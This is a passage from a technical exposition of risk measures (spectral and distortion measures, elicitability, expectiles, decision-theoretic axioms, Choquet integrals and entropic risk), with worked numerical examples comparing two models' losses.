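The slope of $\varphi$ at zero shows how much a measure magnifies rare events, since $\varphi(t)$ is close to $\varphi'(0)\,t$ for small $t$. The slope is 1 for expected loss, 2 for the Dutch measure and 5 for CVaR at level 0.8. For a spectral measure it equals $w(1)$, the weight on the most extreme losses. A concave $\varphi$ never rises above its tangent at zero, so $R(X) \le \varphi'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for nonnegative losses, and the risk is finite whenever the slope and the mean are both finite.

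This guarantee fails when the slope is infinite. Suppose $\varphi(t) = \sqrt{t}$ and the loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x \ge 1$. The mean is 2, but the risk is $1 + \int_1^\infty dx/x$, which is infinite. A finite slope also limits how far apart measures with the same function can be. For $2t - t^2$, Fröhlich and Williamson show that any two of them differ by at most a factor of 4/3 on nonnegative losses. When the slope is infinite, no single factor bounds the difference between every two measures with that function.

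### Families of spectra

Most users pick a spectrum from a one-parameter family. Suppose someone finds a one-in-ten chance of losing 1 exactly as bad as a sure loss of 0.4. That judgement, $\varphi(0.1) = 0.4$, fixes the parameter in each of four common families. In the table, $N$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Family | Distortion $\varphi(t)$ | Parameter | A | B | Risk of losing 1 with probability 0.001 |
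|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (CVaR) | $\min(t/(1-\alpha), 1)$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | 5.20 | 3.00 | 0.004 |
| Exponential | $(1-e^{-kt})/(1-e^{-k})$ | $k = 5.07$ | 5.06 | 2.79 | 0.005 |
| Wang | $N(N^{-1}(t) + \lambda)$ | $\lambda = 1.03$ | 4.95 | 2.69 | 0.020 |
| Power | $t^c$ | $c = 0.398$ | 4.81 | 2.62 | 0.064 |

All four measures rank B ahead of A, and their values for A lie within 10 percent of each other. But the power family gives a one-in-a-thousand event sixteen times as much weight as CVaR does. Ten test cases are too few to show this difference, so whoever chooses the family has to consider disasters that may be missing from the data.

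Dowd and Cotter (2007) object in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* that CVaR's step spectrum makes its user risk-neutral within the tail. If the worst fifth of outcomes consists of two equally likely losses, losses of 10 and 2 count the same as two losses of 6. The exponential spectrum rises smoothly, and its distortion function has a finite slope at zero. The Wang distortion adds $\lambda$ standard deviations to the mean of a normally distributed loss. The Wang and power distortions both have infinite slope at zero, but the Wang distortion magnifies very rare events much less.

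Dowd and Cotter tried to derive the spectrum from the user's utility function. From exponential utility with risk aversion $a$ they took the exponential spectrum with $k = a$. For standard normal losses, the measure rises with $a$ as it should, from 0.28 at $a = 1$ to 1.08 at $a = 5$ and 2.51 at $a = 100$. From power utility with relative risk aversion $c$ they took $w(q) = c(1-q)^{c-1}$, the power family in the table. This measure falls from 0.70 at $c = 0.5$ to 0.10 at $c = 0.9$, so a user with higher risk aversion reports less risk. Because the power spectrum still satisfies all of Acerbi's conditions, Dowd and Cotter conclude that those conditions do not guarantee a sensible measure.

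This happens because $t^c$ falls as $c$ rises, for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Within this family, risk aversion is therefore greatest near $c = 0$ and falls as $c$ rises, until $c = 1$ gives expected loss. Dowd and Cotter also report that the measure peaks near $c = 0.11$ and drops to 0 as $c$ approaches 0, but this is a numerical integration error. At $c = 0.1$, a fifth of the weight lies on the worst ten-millionth of losses, which their grid of about ten million slices could not resolve. They give a value of 1.93 there, while the correct value is about 3.26.

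Their main warning still holds. They moved only by analogy from a utility function, which rescales outcomes, to a spectrum, which weights them by rank. A more direct method is to ask the user what sure loss is as bad as losing 1 with probability $t$, for several values of $t$, including very small ones. If the user accepts a spectral measure, the answers are the values of its distortion function at those $t$.

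For $t = 0.1$, someone using expected loss gets 0.1 and someone using CVaR at level 0.8 gets 0.5. They could compromise on the arithmetic mean, 0.3, or the geometric mean, 0.22. Fröhlich and Williamson looked for a neutral way to combine two measures and found that the possible rules are about as varied as the measures themselves. Choosing a compromise therefore requires a further judgement that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

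### Elicitability and expectiles

A bank also has to forecast the risk of tomorrow's loss, but afterwards it observes only the loss, not the distribution it came from. To compare forecasters, a supervisor needs a scoring rule $S(x, y)$, which gives the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the loss is $y$. A risk measure is elicitable if, for some scoring rule, its correct value is always the unique forecast with the smallest expected penalty.

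Expected loss is elicitable through squared error, $(x-y)^2$. A quantile at level $\alpha$ is elicitable, provided it is unique, through a rule whose penalty is $\alpha$ per unit when the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it is too high. Under an unsuitable rule, a wrong forecast can have a lower expected penalty than the correct one. If a supervisor scored forecasts of A's CVaR at level 0.8 by squared error, the correct forecast of 6 would have an expected penalty of 23.6, while a forecast of 2 would have an expected penalty of only 7.6.

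No rule works for CVaR alone. Osband showed in 1985 that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must have that value too. The reason is that the expected penalty under a mixture is the average of the expected penalties under its parts, so a forecast that is best for both parts is best for the mixture. A has a CVaR of 6 at level 0.8, and so does a sure loss of 6. If a fair coin decides between them, the loss is 10 with probability 0.05 and 6 with probability 0.5, so the worst fifth of outcomes averages

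$$\frac{0.05 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 6}{0.2} = 7.$$

Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proved that every spectral measure except expected loss fails in this way.

CVaR becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the quantile at the same level. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* presents Fissler and Ziegel's proof of this, which also covers mixtures of finitely many CVaRs when reported with their quantiles. The quantile helps because, by the minimisation formula, once $c$ is the correct quantile, CVaR is the mean of $c + \max(y-c, 0)/(1-\alpha)$, and means are elicitable. The coin example is no longer a problem, because the quantile is 2 for A and 6 for the sure loss. However, forecasters are scored on the pair, so one with better CVaR forecasts can still lose because of poor quantile forecasts.

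Expectiles are coherent and elicitable without any companion. The expectile at level $\tau$ is the forecast $e$ that minimises an asymmetric squared error, with weight $\tau$ on losses above the forecast and $1-\tau$ on losses below it. It satisfies

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(X-e,0)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(e-X,0)].$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile $e$ is the mean. At $\tau = 0.8$, the average shortfall below $e$ is four times the average excess above it, which gives $e = 3.85$ for A and $e = 2.63$ for B. Both sides of the equation are expectations, so if two distributions satisfy it with the same $e$, so does any mixture of them.

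A position is acceptable under the expectile at level 0.8 if its expected gains are at least four times its expected losses. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable positions are then acceptable too, and the measure is coherent. Expectiles are coherent at every level $\tau$ from one half upwards. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) recounts that Ziegel, and independently Bellini and Bignozzi, proved that no other law-invariant coherent measures are elicitable.

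Expectiles with $\tau$ above one half are coherent and elicitable, but *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) shows that they are not comonotonically additive. The expectile at level 0.8 has the fundamental function $4t/(1+3t)$ and is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure with that function, as the Dutch measure is for $2t - t^2$. The spectral measure with the same function gives A a risk of 4.13. Under the expectile, as with the chi-square ball, the layers of A's loss need more capital separately (4.13) than together (3.85). Kou and Peng showed that VaR and expected loss are the only elicitable distortion risk measures, even if non-concave distortions are allowed. A measure that is both elicitable and comonotonically additive must therefore lack coherence or risk aversion.

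Researchers disagree about how much elicitability matters. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in 2011 that supervisors need it to check forecasts against past losses, and *Expectile Quadrangle and Applications* (2023) recommends expectiles for forecasting for this reason. Föllmer and Weber name Acerbi and Szekely, and Davis, among those with other views of its relevance to such checks. Part of the disagreement is about what the checks are meant to do. Ziegel accepts that tests can show whether one forecaster's CVaR figures fit the observed losses, but points out that these tests do not rank competing forecasters.

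In machine learning, elicitability matters when a model's output is a risk figure, such as the CVaR of each patient's recovery time, because training and comparing such models requires a suitable scoring rule. It does not matter for choosing between A and B, since anyone with the test losses of both can calculate their CVaRs directly. A learner can also minimise CVaR without elicitability, because CVaR only has to be the minimum value of Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, not the forecast that attains it. Elicitability is therefore a weak reason to prefer an expectile to CVaR when judging models by their losses.

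## The preference axioms that lead to these measures

Decision theorists impose conditions, called axioms, on a person's preferences between uncertain losses, then prove what form a measure representing those preferences must take. A measure $R$ represents the preferences if the person finds loss $X$ at least as good as loss $Y$ exactly when $R(X) \le R(Y)$. Expected loss, spectral measures and coherent measures all follow from theorems of this kind, which differ mainly in how much of the independence axiom they keep.

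### Expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered lotteries, which are losses with known probabilities. For two lotteries $P$ and $Q$, let $tP + (1-t)Q$ be the lottery in which a biased coin selects $P$ with probability $t$ and $Q$ otherwise. Their four axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$, and $Q$ as $S$, then $P$ is at least as good as $S$.
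- Continuity: if $Q$ ranks between $P$ and $S$, some mixture of $P$ and $S$ is exactly as bad as $Q$.
- Independence: $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ if and only if $tP + (1-t)S$ is at least as good as $tQ + (1-t)S$, for every $S$ and every $t$ strictly between 0 and 1.

Engineers still start from these axioms. For example, *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2026) starts from them to allocate network capacity among users. According to the expected utility theorem, a person satisfies the axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]$ for some function $\ell$. The function is unique up to the choice of its zero and its unit.

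The running example shows where the expectation comes from. All losses of A and B lie between 0 and 10. By continuity, each sure loss $x$ in this range is exactly as bad as some lottery that gives 10 with probability $\ell(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a person's answers are $\ell(1) = 0.05$, $\ell(2) = 0.12$ and $\ell(3) = 0.20$. By independence, they can replace each possible loss in A or B by its equivalent lottery without making the whole any better or worse. After all the replacements, only the losses 0 and 10 remain. The probability of 10 is then

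$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.12 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.156$$

for A, and $0.7 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.144$ for B, so this person prefers B. In general the probability of the worst loss is $\sum_i p_i\,\ell(x_i)$, which is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]$. The average enters through the replacements, and without independence nothing would permit them.

Expected loss follows from the theorem only if $\ell$ is also linear. Fröhlich and Williamson describe the usual practice in machine learning as this special case. The engineer fixes a loss function beforehand, treats its values as the outcomes and applies expected utility theory to them with $\ell(x) = x$.

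Independence implies that a mixture of two equally bad lotteries is as bad as either one, and CVaR violates this. A coin toss between A and a sure loss of 6 has a CVaR of 7 at level 0.8, although each alone has a CVaR of 6. Someone who ranks losses by CVaR would therefore accept a sure loss of up to 7 to avoid a coin toss between two prospects they consider no worse than losing 6.

### Mixing payments instead of probabilities

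Yaari kept an independence axiom but applied it to mixtures of the lotteries' payments instead of coin tosses between lotteries. Mixing two lists of equally likely losses this way means sorting both and averaging them position by position. An equal mixture of A and B has the losses 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. A coin toss between A and B would leave a 5 percent chance of losing 10, whereas the payment mixture never loses more than 6.5.

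EconPort's *The Dual Theory* lists five axioms for Yaari's theory. The person's preferences depend only on the distributions of the losses, they are complete and transitive, and they are continuous. The person also never prefers a lottery that is at least as likely as another to exceed every loss level. The fifth axiom is dual independence: if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$, the payment mixture of $P$ with any $S$ is at least as good as the same mixture of $Q$ with $S$. For losses between 0 and 1, these axioms hold if and only if the person ranks losses by

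$$R_\varphi(X) = \int_0^1 \varphi\big(P(X > x)\big)\,dx$$

for some continuous and increasing $\varphi$, which is a distortion risk measure.

The proof can follow the same route as before, with certainty equivalents in place of equivalent lotteries. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the sure loss that is exactly as bad as losing 1 with probability $t$. Dividing A's losses by 10 brings them into the required range. The result is a payment mixture of three simple lotteries, which lose 1 with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and have shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the mixture. By dual independence, the person can replace each lottery by its certainty equivalent, which leaves a sure loss of

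$$0.1\,\varphi(0.8) + 0.1\,\varphi(0.4) + 0.8\,\varphi(0.1).$$

With $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$ this is 0.312, or 3.12 on A's original scale, as in the layer calculation for spectral measures.

No utility curve appears, so multiplying all losses by the same factor never changes the person's preference between two lotteries, but making both lotteries depend on a coin toss can. With the same $\varphi$, a sure loss of 0.15 is better than a one-in-ten chance of losing 1, whose certainty equivalent is 0.19. Suppose each applies only if a fair coin lands heads. The sure loss becomes a loss of 0.15 with probability 0.5, worth $0.15 \times 0.75 = 0.1125$, and the gamble becomes a 5 percent chance of losing 1, worth 0.0975, so the gamble is now better. Maurice Allais made violations of independence like this one famous. According to EconPort, the dual theory explains behaviour at odds with expected utility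 but creates anomalies of its own that are the exact reverse.

Yaari's axioms do not require risk aversion. They allow any continuous $\varphi$, but only a concave one gives a spectral measure. VaR satisfies every axiom except continuity, which it fails because a tiny shift of probability can make a quantile jump.

### A utility curve and a distortion together

Quiggin's rank-dependent utility allows both departures from expected loss at once. For a nonnegative $\ell$, it ranks losses by

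$$\int_0^\infty \varphi\big(P(\ell(X) > x)\big)\,dx.$$

In *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025) describe $\ell$ as capturing an attitude to wealth and $\varphi$ an attitude to risk. They point out that a linear $\varphi$ gives expected utility and a linear $\ell$ gives Yaari's theory. CVaR belongs to the linear-$\ell$ case.

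The curve $\ell$ and the distortion $\varphi$ can reinforce each other. The certainty equivalents below use $\ell(x) = x^2$ and $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Curve only | 3.41 | 2.35 |
| Distortion only | 3.12 | 2.51 |
| Both | 4.60 | 2.56 |

Someone could prefer B solely because they dislike large losses as such, or solely because they give extra weight to bad ranks, so we cannot tell which reason applies from a single choice between A and B.

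Rank-dependent utility weakens Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart to independence. Suppose two options have the same loss if some event happens. Under Savage's principle, changing that common loss never changes the preference between them. Under rank-dependent utility, this holds as long as the cases have the same order from best to worst under all the options, before and after the change. A change that moves the common loss past other losses in the ranking alters their weights, and the preference can reverse.

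Many applications use a $\varphi$ that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. This gives extra weight to both the worst and the best outcomes, and the measure is not coherent. Jin and colleagues found ways to optimise decisions under such weights too. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, which builds on rank-dependent utility, uses weights of this shape. According to Fröhlich and Williamson, its defenders offer it only as a description of behaviour. A theory's fit to what people do is poor evidence for how an engineer should rank models, so $\varphi$ needs a separate normative justification.

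### Independence only where hedging is impossible

The theories so far take probabilities as given. Savage derived a precise probability for every event from preferences. Fröhlich and Williamson object that someone who follows his axioms must have an exact betting rate on whether 24 men in Bulgaria are standing on their heads. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler (1989) dropped the requirement that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

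He did so by limiting independence to comonotonic prospects, those that rise and fall together. Alain Chateauneuf published a version in 1994 that applies directly to amounts of money. Translated to losses, his main axiom is that if $X$ and $Y$ are equally bad, and $Z$ is comonotonic with each of them, then $X + Z$ and $Y + Z$ are equally bad. Adding $Z$ cannot hedge $X$ or $Y$, so it gives no reason to start preferring one to the other. A person whose preferences satisfy this axiom and are complete, transitive, monotone and continuous ranks losses by a Choquet integral.

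This integral uses a capacity $\mu$, which assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event and never less to a larger event than to a smaller one it contains. It can be read as a list of certainty equivalents, where $\mu(E)$ is the sure loss exactly as bad as losing 1 if $E$ happens. Suppose a delivery firm faces a winter that will be mild, snowy or icy, and its manager has these values:

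| Event | Mild | Snow | Ice | Mild or snow | Mild or ice | Snow or ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Let $X$ be a loss of 1 in a mild winter, 3 in a snowy one and 8 in an icy one. It consists of a sure loss of 1, a further 2 if there is snow or ice, and a further 5 if there is ice. These layers are comonotonic, so the manager can replace each by its certainty equivalent:

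$$\int X\,d\mu = 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3 = 3.5.$$

The result equals the expected loss with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on mild, snowy and icy winters. Let $Y$ be a loss of 6 in a mild winter, 3 in a snowy one and 0 in an icy one. Its integral is $3 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.7 = 4.8$, which is the expected loss with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight on a mild winter rises from 0.5 when it is the best case to 0.7 when it is the worst. The weights stay fixed among losses that rank the three winters in the same order, and the manager then behaves like someone who minimises expected loss.

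$X$ and $Y$ partly offset each other. Their sum is 7, 6 and 8 in the three winters, and its integral is $6 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 7.1$, below the total of their separate integrals, $3.5 + 4.8 = 8.3$. The hedge leaves the manager better off, but the axioms stated so far do not guarantee this, and with other capacities hedging could leave the manager worse off.

Chateauneuf's axiom of uncertainty aversion rules that out. If $X$ and $Y$ are equally bad and $Z$ is comonotonic with $Y$, then $X + Z$ must be at least as good as $Y + Z$, since $Z$ may hedge $X$ but cannot hedge $Y$. To see what this implies for the capacity, take two events $E$ and $F$. Let $X$ be a loss of 1 if $E$ happens, $Y$ the equally bad sure loss $\mu(E)$, and $Z$ a loss of 1 if $F$ happens. A sure loss is comonotonic with everything, so $X + Z$ is at least as good as $\mu(E) + Z$, and its integral is at most $\mu(E) + \mu(F)$. Splitting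 $X + Z$ into two comonotonic losses, as in the proof that $\varphi$ is concave, shows that its integral is also $\mu(E \cup F) + \mu(E \cap F)$. Therefore

$$\mu(E \cup F) + \mu(E \cap F) \le \mu(E) + \mu(F).$$

A capacity with this property is submodular. The manager's capacity is submodular because snow and ice have values of 0.4 and 0.3 separately but only 0.5 together. When the capacity is submodular, the Choquet integral is a coherent risk measure, equal to the largest expected loss over all probability distributions that give no event a higher value than $\mu$ does.

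If the person has a probability distribution $P$, and $\mu$ depends on an event only through its probability, then $\mu(E) = \varphi(P(E))$ and the Choquet integral becomes Yaari's formula. If events of every probability exist, $\mu$ is submodular exactly when $\varphi$ is concave. Schmeidler's theory therefore leads to spectral measures when an uncertainty-averse person trusts a single distribution.

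### The worst case over a set of distributions

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, weakened independence further. Their certainty-independence axiom applies only when both options are mixed with the same sure outcome. In their framework, a mixture is a coin toss in each state of the world, and the person follows expected utility for these tosses, so the loss value $\ell$ of a mixture is the weighted average of the loss values of its two outcomes.

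They added uncertainty aversion in the form that a mixture of two equally bad options is at least as good as either. With completeness, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and the condition that the person is not indifferent between everything, they proved that the person ranks losses by

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(X)]$$

for a unique closed convex set $\mathcal{Q}$. They worked with utilities and a minimum, hence the name "maxmin".

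With $\ell(x) = x$, each axiom of coherence follows from a condition on preferences. Let $R(X)$ be the certainty equivalent of $X$. By certainty-independence, mixing both $X$ and the sure loss $R(X)$ with a sure loss $c$ keeps them equally bad, so

$$R(tX + (1-t)c) = tR(X) + (1-t)c.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives positive homogeneity, and combining that with $t = \tfrac12$ gives translation equivariance. For subadditivity, shift $Y$ by the constant $R(X) - R(Y)$, so that it becomes exactly as bad as $X$. By uncertainty aversion, an equal mixture of $X$ and the shifted $Y$ has a certainty equivalent of at most $R(X)$. Written out, this is

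$$\tfrac12 R(X+Y) + \tfrac12\big(R(X) - R(Y)\big) \le R(X),$$

which simplifies to $R(X+Y) \le R(X) + R(Y)$. The theorem on worst cases over reweighted data then supplies the set $\mathcal{Q}$.

Subadditivity here follows from a preference for hedging among people who do not know the probabilities, rather than from arguments about mergers or margin accounts. Someone choosing a model might share this preference.

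Every Choquet integral with a submodular capacity is a worst case of this kind, but the reverse is false. The worst case over a chi-square ball depends on how far apart the losses are, not only on their order, so no capacity reproduces it. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened the axioms further. They required only that a preference between two mixtures should not reverse when the sure outcome they share is replaced by another and the weights stay the same. Föllmer and Weber explain that a convex risk measure, which need not be positively homogeneous, then replaces the expectation in expected utility. In 2023, Laeven and Stadje combined both of these theories with rank-dependent weights.

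| Theory | Part of independence given up | Measure that ranks losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | Mean of $\ell(X)$, or expected loss if $\ell$ is linear |
| Yaari's dual theory | Coin-toss mixtures, replaced by payment mixtures | Distortion measure, spectral if $\varphi$ is concave |
| Rank-dependent utility | Changes in a common loss that alter the ranks | Distortion measure of $\ell(X)$ |
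| Choquet expected utility | Losses that can hedge one another | Choquet integral, coherent if $\mu$ is submodular |
| Maxmin expected utility | All mixtures except those with sure outcomes | Coherent measure of $\ell(X)$ |
| Variational preferences | Also changes in the weight of the sure outcome | Convex measure of $\ell(X)$ |

### What Ellsberg's urns rule out

Ellsberg's bets distinguish theories that require a probability distribution from those that do not. Suppose a person loses 100 for naming the wrong colour. They are indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the urn whose mix of colours is known.

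No distortion measure with an increasing $\varphi$, and therefore no spectral measure, however risk-averse, can represent Ellsberg's preferences. Suppose one did, and let $p$ be the probability of red in the unknown urn. Naming black there has a risk of $100\,\varphi(p)$, and naming red has a risk of $100\,\varphi(1-p)$. The person is indifferent between the colours, so these are equal. Since $\tfrac12$ lies between $p$ and $1-p$, and $\varphi$ is increasing, $\varphi(\tfrac12)$ must have the same value. But $100\,\varphi(\tfrac12)$ is the risk of a bet on the known urn, so the person cannot strictly prefer that bet.

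A capacity can express these preferences. Let $\mu$ be 0.5 for each colour in the known urn and 0.6 for each colour in the unknown one. The bets then have risks of 50 and 60. Someone who thinks the proportion of red in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent gets the same risks by assuming the worst case. Gilboa also used non-additive measures to explain the preferences, replacing Savage's sure-thing principle with weaker axioms.

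The example also shows why independence has to be dropped. Betting half the stake on red and half on black in the unknown urn gives a sure loss of 50, although each bet alone is as bad as a sure loss of 60. Under full independence, mixing two equally bad bets could not improve on them.

Because law-invariant measures cannot produce this pattern, some theorists, including Larry Epstein, call anyone who relies on a single distribution neutral towards ambiguity. Fröhlich and Williamson think this goes too far, since a spectral measure can be read as aversion to "hallucinated" ambiguity around that distribution. But this imagined ambiguity is the same for both urns, and Ellsberg's subjects respond to a difference between them, so Epstein's description seems better on this point.

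The limitation matters when some probabilities are better known than others. Suppose two models each fail in 5 percent of recorded cases, with equally large losses, but one has 20,000 records and the other has 20. A spectral measure gives both estimated distributions the same value. To prefer the well-tested model, an engineer needs to consider a set of possible distributions for each model, with a wider set for the model that has fewer records.

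### Axioms for CVaR alone

None of these theorems leads to CVaR in particular. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, wanted to know what would, after the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had replaced VaR at level 0.99 by CVaR at level 0.975 for market risk. A tail event of a loss is an event in which the loss takes its largest values, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Their axioms are monotonicity, law invariance and two others:

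- Prudence: if losses $X_1, X_2, \dots$ converge to $X$ in every case and $R(X_k)$ has a limit, that limit is at least $R(X)$.
- No reward for concentration: there is an event $E$ such that $R(X+Y) = R(X) + R(Y)$ whenever $E$ is a tail event of both $X$ and $Y$.

Suppose $R$ is defined for all losses with a finite mean, events of every probability exist, and a sure loss of 1 has a risk of 1. Then the axioms hold if and only if $R$ is CVaR at level $1 - P(E)$. Subadditivity follows without being assumed. Wang and Zitikis show that none of the four axioms follows from the other three.

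$E$ stands for a crisis. If two positions both suffer their largest losses in the same crisis, a regulator should not reduce the capital for holding them together, even if their losses are ordered differently within the crisis. Comonotonic additivity is weaker because it applies only if the losses have the same order across all outcomes. Wang and Zitikis give a real example from 2009, when the six worst days for three American share indices coincided. CVaR at the matching level gives no capital reduction for holding all three.

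VaR satisfies the other three axioms but not this one. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases and two losses, both equal to 10 in the tenth case. The first loss is also 5 in the ninth case, the second is also 5 in the eighth, and both are otherwise 0. At level 0.9, each loss has a VaR of 5, and so does their sum. VaR therefore gives a discount for combining the losses, even though their worst outcomes occur together.

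Prudence excludes expected loss, which satisfies the other three axioms. For example, a gain of $k$ with probability $1/k$ and nothing otherwise has an expected loss of −1 for every $k$. If the winning event shrinks as $k$ grows, there is no gain in the limit, so prudence requires the expected loss to approach a value of at least 0, but it stays at −1. CVaR satisfies prudence because it ignores the best outcomes. The example depends on unbounded gains. If losses cannot be negative, as with squared error, expected loss is prudent by Fatou's lemma, and so is any mixture of the mean and CVaR at the level set by $E$. For such losses, the four axioms do not single out CVaR.

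Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, call the axiom on concentration "arguably quite strong" because it prescribes an additive form. They replace it with concentration aversion, under which the combined risk of two given losses is greatest when they share a tail event. Every measure with this property is a function of the mean and CVaR, and adding monotonicity, translation equivariance and a form of prudence again leaves only CVaR. Amarante and Liebrich (2024), in *Distortion risk measures*, give another set of axioms for CVaR and link them to those of Wang and Zitikis. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) derives CVaR within a wider family of measures, again without assuming subadditivity.

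### Ranking losses and setting capital

Wang and Zitikis write for a regulator, and their axioms concern amounts of capital, whereas von Neumann, Yaari and Schmeidler ask how a person should choose. Some theorists treat these as separate problems, and there are good reasons to do so even where the formulas are the same.

Preferences determine only a ranking. If $R$ represents them, so does $R^3$, but a regulator cannot use the two interchangeably to set capital. The certainty equivalent, which is the sure loss that is as bad as the risk, fixes the units, though it need not equal the capital requirement. Under the squared-penalty rule for acceptable positions, a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 required capital of 6.84 to make the remaining risk tolerable, but its certainty equivalent under the same penalty is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 100} \approx 3.16$. The two amounts are equal for a coherent measure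 used with $\ell(x) = x$ and a tolerance of zero.

A regulator who wants to cover severe losses can accept that CVaR ignores how a model does in its best cases. An engineer choosing a model has no reason to ignore those cases, since a model that does better in them and no worse in the others is better. Wang and Zitikis's argument therefore supports CVaR for bank capital but not for choosing models, where a mixture of CVaR and the mean avoids this problem.

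An engineer who appeals to coherence has to accept the preference version of each axiom, in particular a preference for hedging. An engineer who adopts a spectral measure also has to accept law invariance, and therefore indifference between Ellsberg's urns.

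## Risk aversion through the shape of the loss

Someone who prefers B to A can keep the expectation and make the loss function convex, so that one loss of 10 counts for more than five losses of 2. A defender of the mean would recommend this, and expected utility theory permits it because its axioms do not fix the shape of the curve $\ell$. It is also convenient, because the result is another loss function and a learner still minimises an average over the training cases. Squared error, for example, is a convex function of absolute error.

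### Certainty equivalents

Let $\ell$ be increasing and convex. The certainty equivalent of $X$ under this curve is

$$C_\ell(X) = \ell^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]\big).$$

The squared curve $\ell(x) = x^2$, which gave 3.41 for A and 2.35 for B, is already enough to make B preferable. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, give an approximation which, translated to losses, is

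$$C_\ell(X) \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\ell''(\mathbb{E}[X])}{\ell'(\mathbb{E}[X])}\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The ratio $\ell''/\ell'$, the curvature of $\ell$ relative to its slope, is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion. The approximation is excellent for B (2.35) but poor for A (3.9), whose largest loss is far from its mean.

Applying a convex curve to the loss gives the same ranking of two models as a law-invariant coherent measure whenever one model has the lower CVaR at every level. The rankings can differ when the models' CVaR curves cross. Shifting or rescaling all the losses also affects the two methods differently.

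### Why only the mean is coherent

A coherent measure must be translation equivariant, and few curves allow this. Fix a constant $c$ and consider the shifted curve $\ell(x + c)$. If $C_\ell$ is translation equivariant, the shifted curve gives every random loss the same certainty equivalent as $\ell$ does. By the expected utility theorem, two curves that rank all losses alike differ only in their zero and their unit, so

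$$\ell(x + c) = a\,\ell(x) + b$$

for some $a > 0$ and $b$ that depend on $c$. Differentiating once gives $\ell'(x+c) = a\,\ell'(x)$, and differentiating twice gives $\ell''(x+c) = a\,\ell''(x)$. The ratio $\ell''/\ell'$ is therefore the same at $x + c$ as at $x$. Since $c$ was arbitrary, the ratio is a constant $\tau$. If $\tau = 0$ the curve is linear, and otherwise it is exponential.

Positive homogeneity leads to a similar equation for $\ell(\lambda x)$, and the same steps show that $x\,\ell''(x)/\ell'(x)$ is constant for positive losses. The solutions are powers and the logarithm, but a risk-averse person would not apply the logarithm or powers below one to losses, because they are concave. A coherent measure needs both properties, so $\tau x$ must be the same for every $x$. This forces $\tau = 0$, which leaves only the expected loss.

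The certainty equivalent under squared loss is not translation equivariant, so adding the same fee to every loss can reverse the ranking of two predictors. With a fee of 11, the certainty equivalents become 13.29 for A and 13.31 for B, and A now ranks ahead of B.

Bäuerle and Shushi (2019), in *Risk management with Tail Quasi-Linear Means*, credit Müller (2007) with the result about certainty equivalents. They studied a variant that applies the curve only to losses beyond VaR, and found that CVaR is the only coherent member of that family when losses are continuous.

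The scale on which losses are measured determines whether this counts against curved loss functions or against coherence. Denuit, Dhaene and colleagues (2006), in *Risk measurement with equivalent utility principles*, object that most risk measures in the financial literature correspond to linear utilities, which limits where they apply. Fröhlich and Williamson assume a linear scale for their coherence axioms, so on their account any curve must be applied before the risk measure. Rank-dependent utility follows this order by applying a distortion risk measure to $\ell(X)$. If the distortion is concave, the result is coherent as a function of $\ell(X)$ but usually not as a function of $X$.

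### Entropic risk and tilted loss

The exponential curve gives the entropic risk measure,

$$\text{Ent}_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau X}\big], \qquad \tau > 0.$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the measure is 5.61 for A and 2.36 for B. B becomes preferable at about $\tau = 0.07$. The measure approaches the expected loss as $\tau$ approaches 0, and the largest loss as $\tau$ grows. For normally distributed losses it equals the mean plus $\tau/2$ times the variance.

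Entropic risk is translation equivariant, monotone and convex, but not positively homogeneous. Doubling all of A's losses raises its value from 5.6 to 15.4, which is more than double. In general

$$\text{Ent}_\tau(\lambda X) = \lambda\,\text{Ent}_{\lambda\tau}(X),$$

so rescaling the losses has the same effect on the ranking as changing $\tau$. If an analyst switches to a unit ten times as large and leaves $\tau$ at 0.5, the ranking is the one for $\tau = 0.05$ in the old units, and A comes first.

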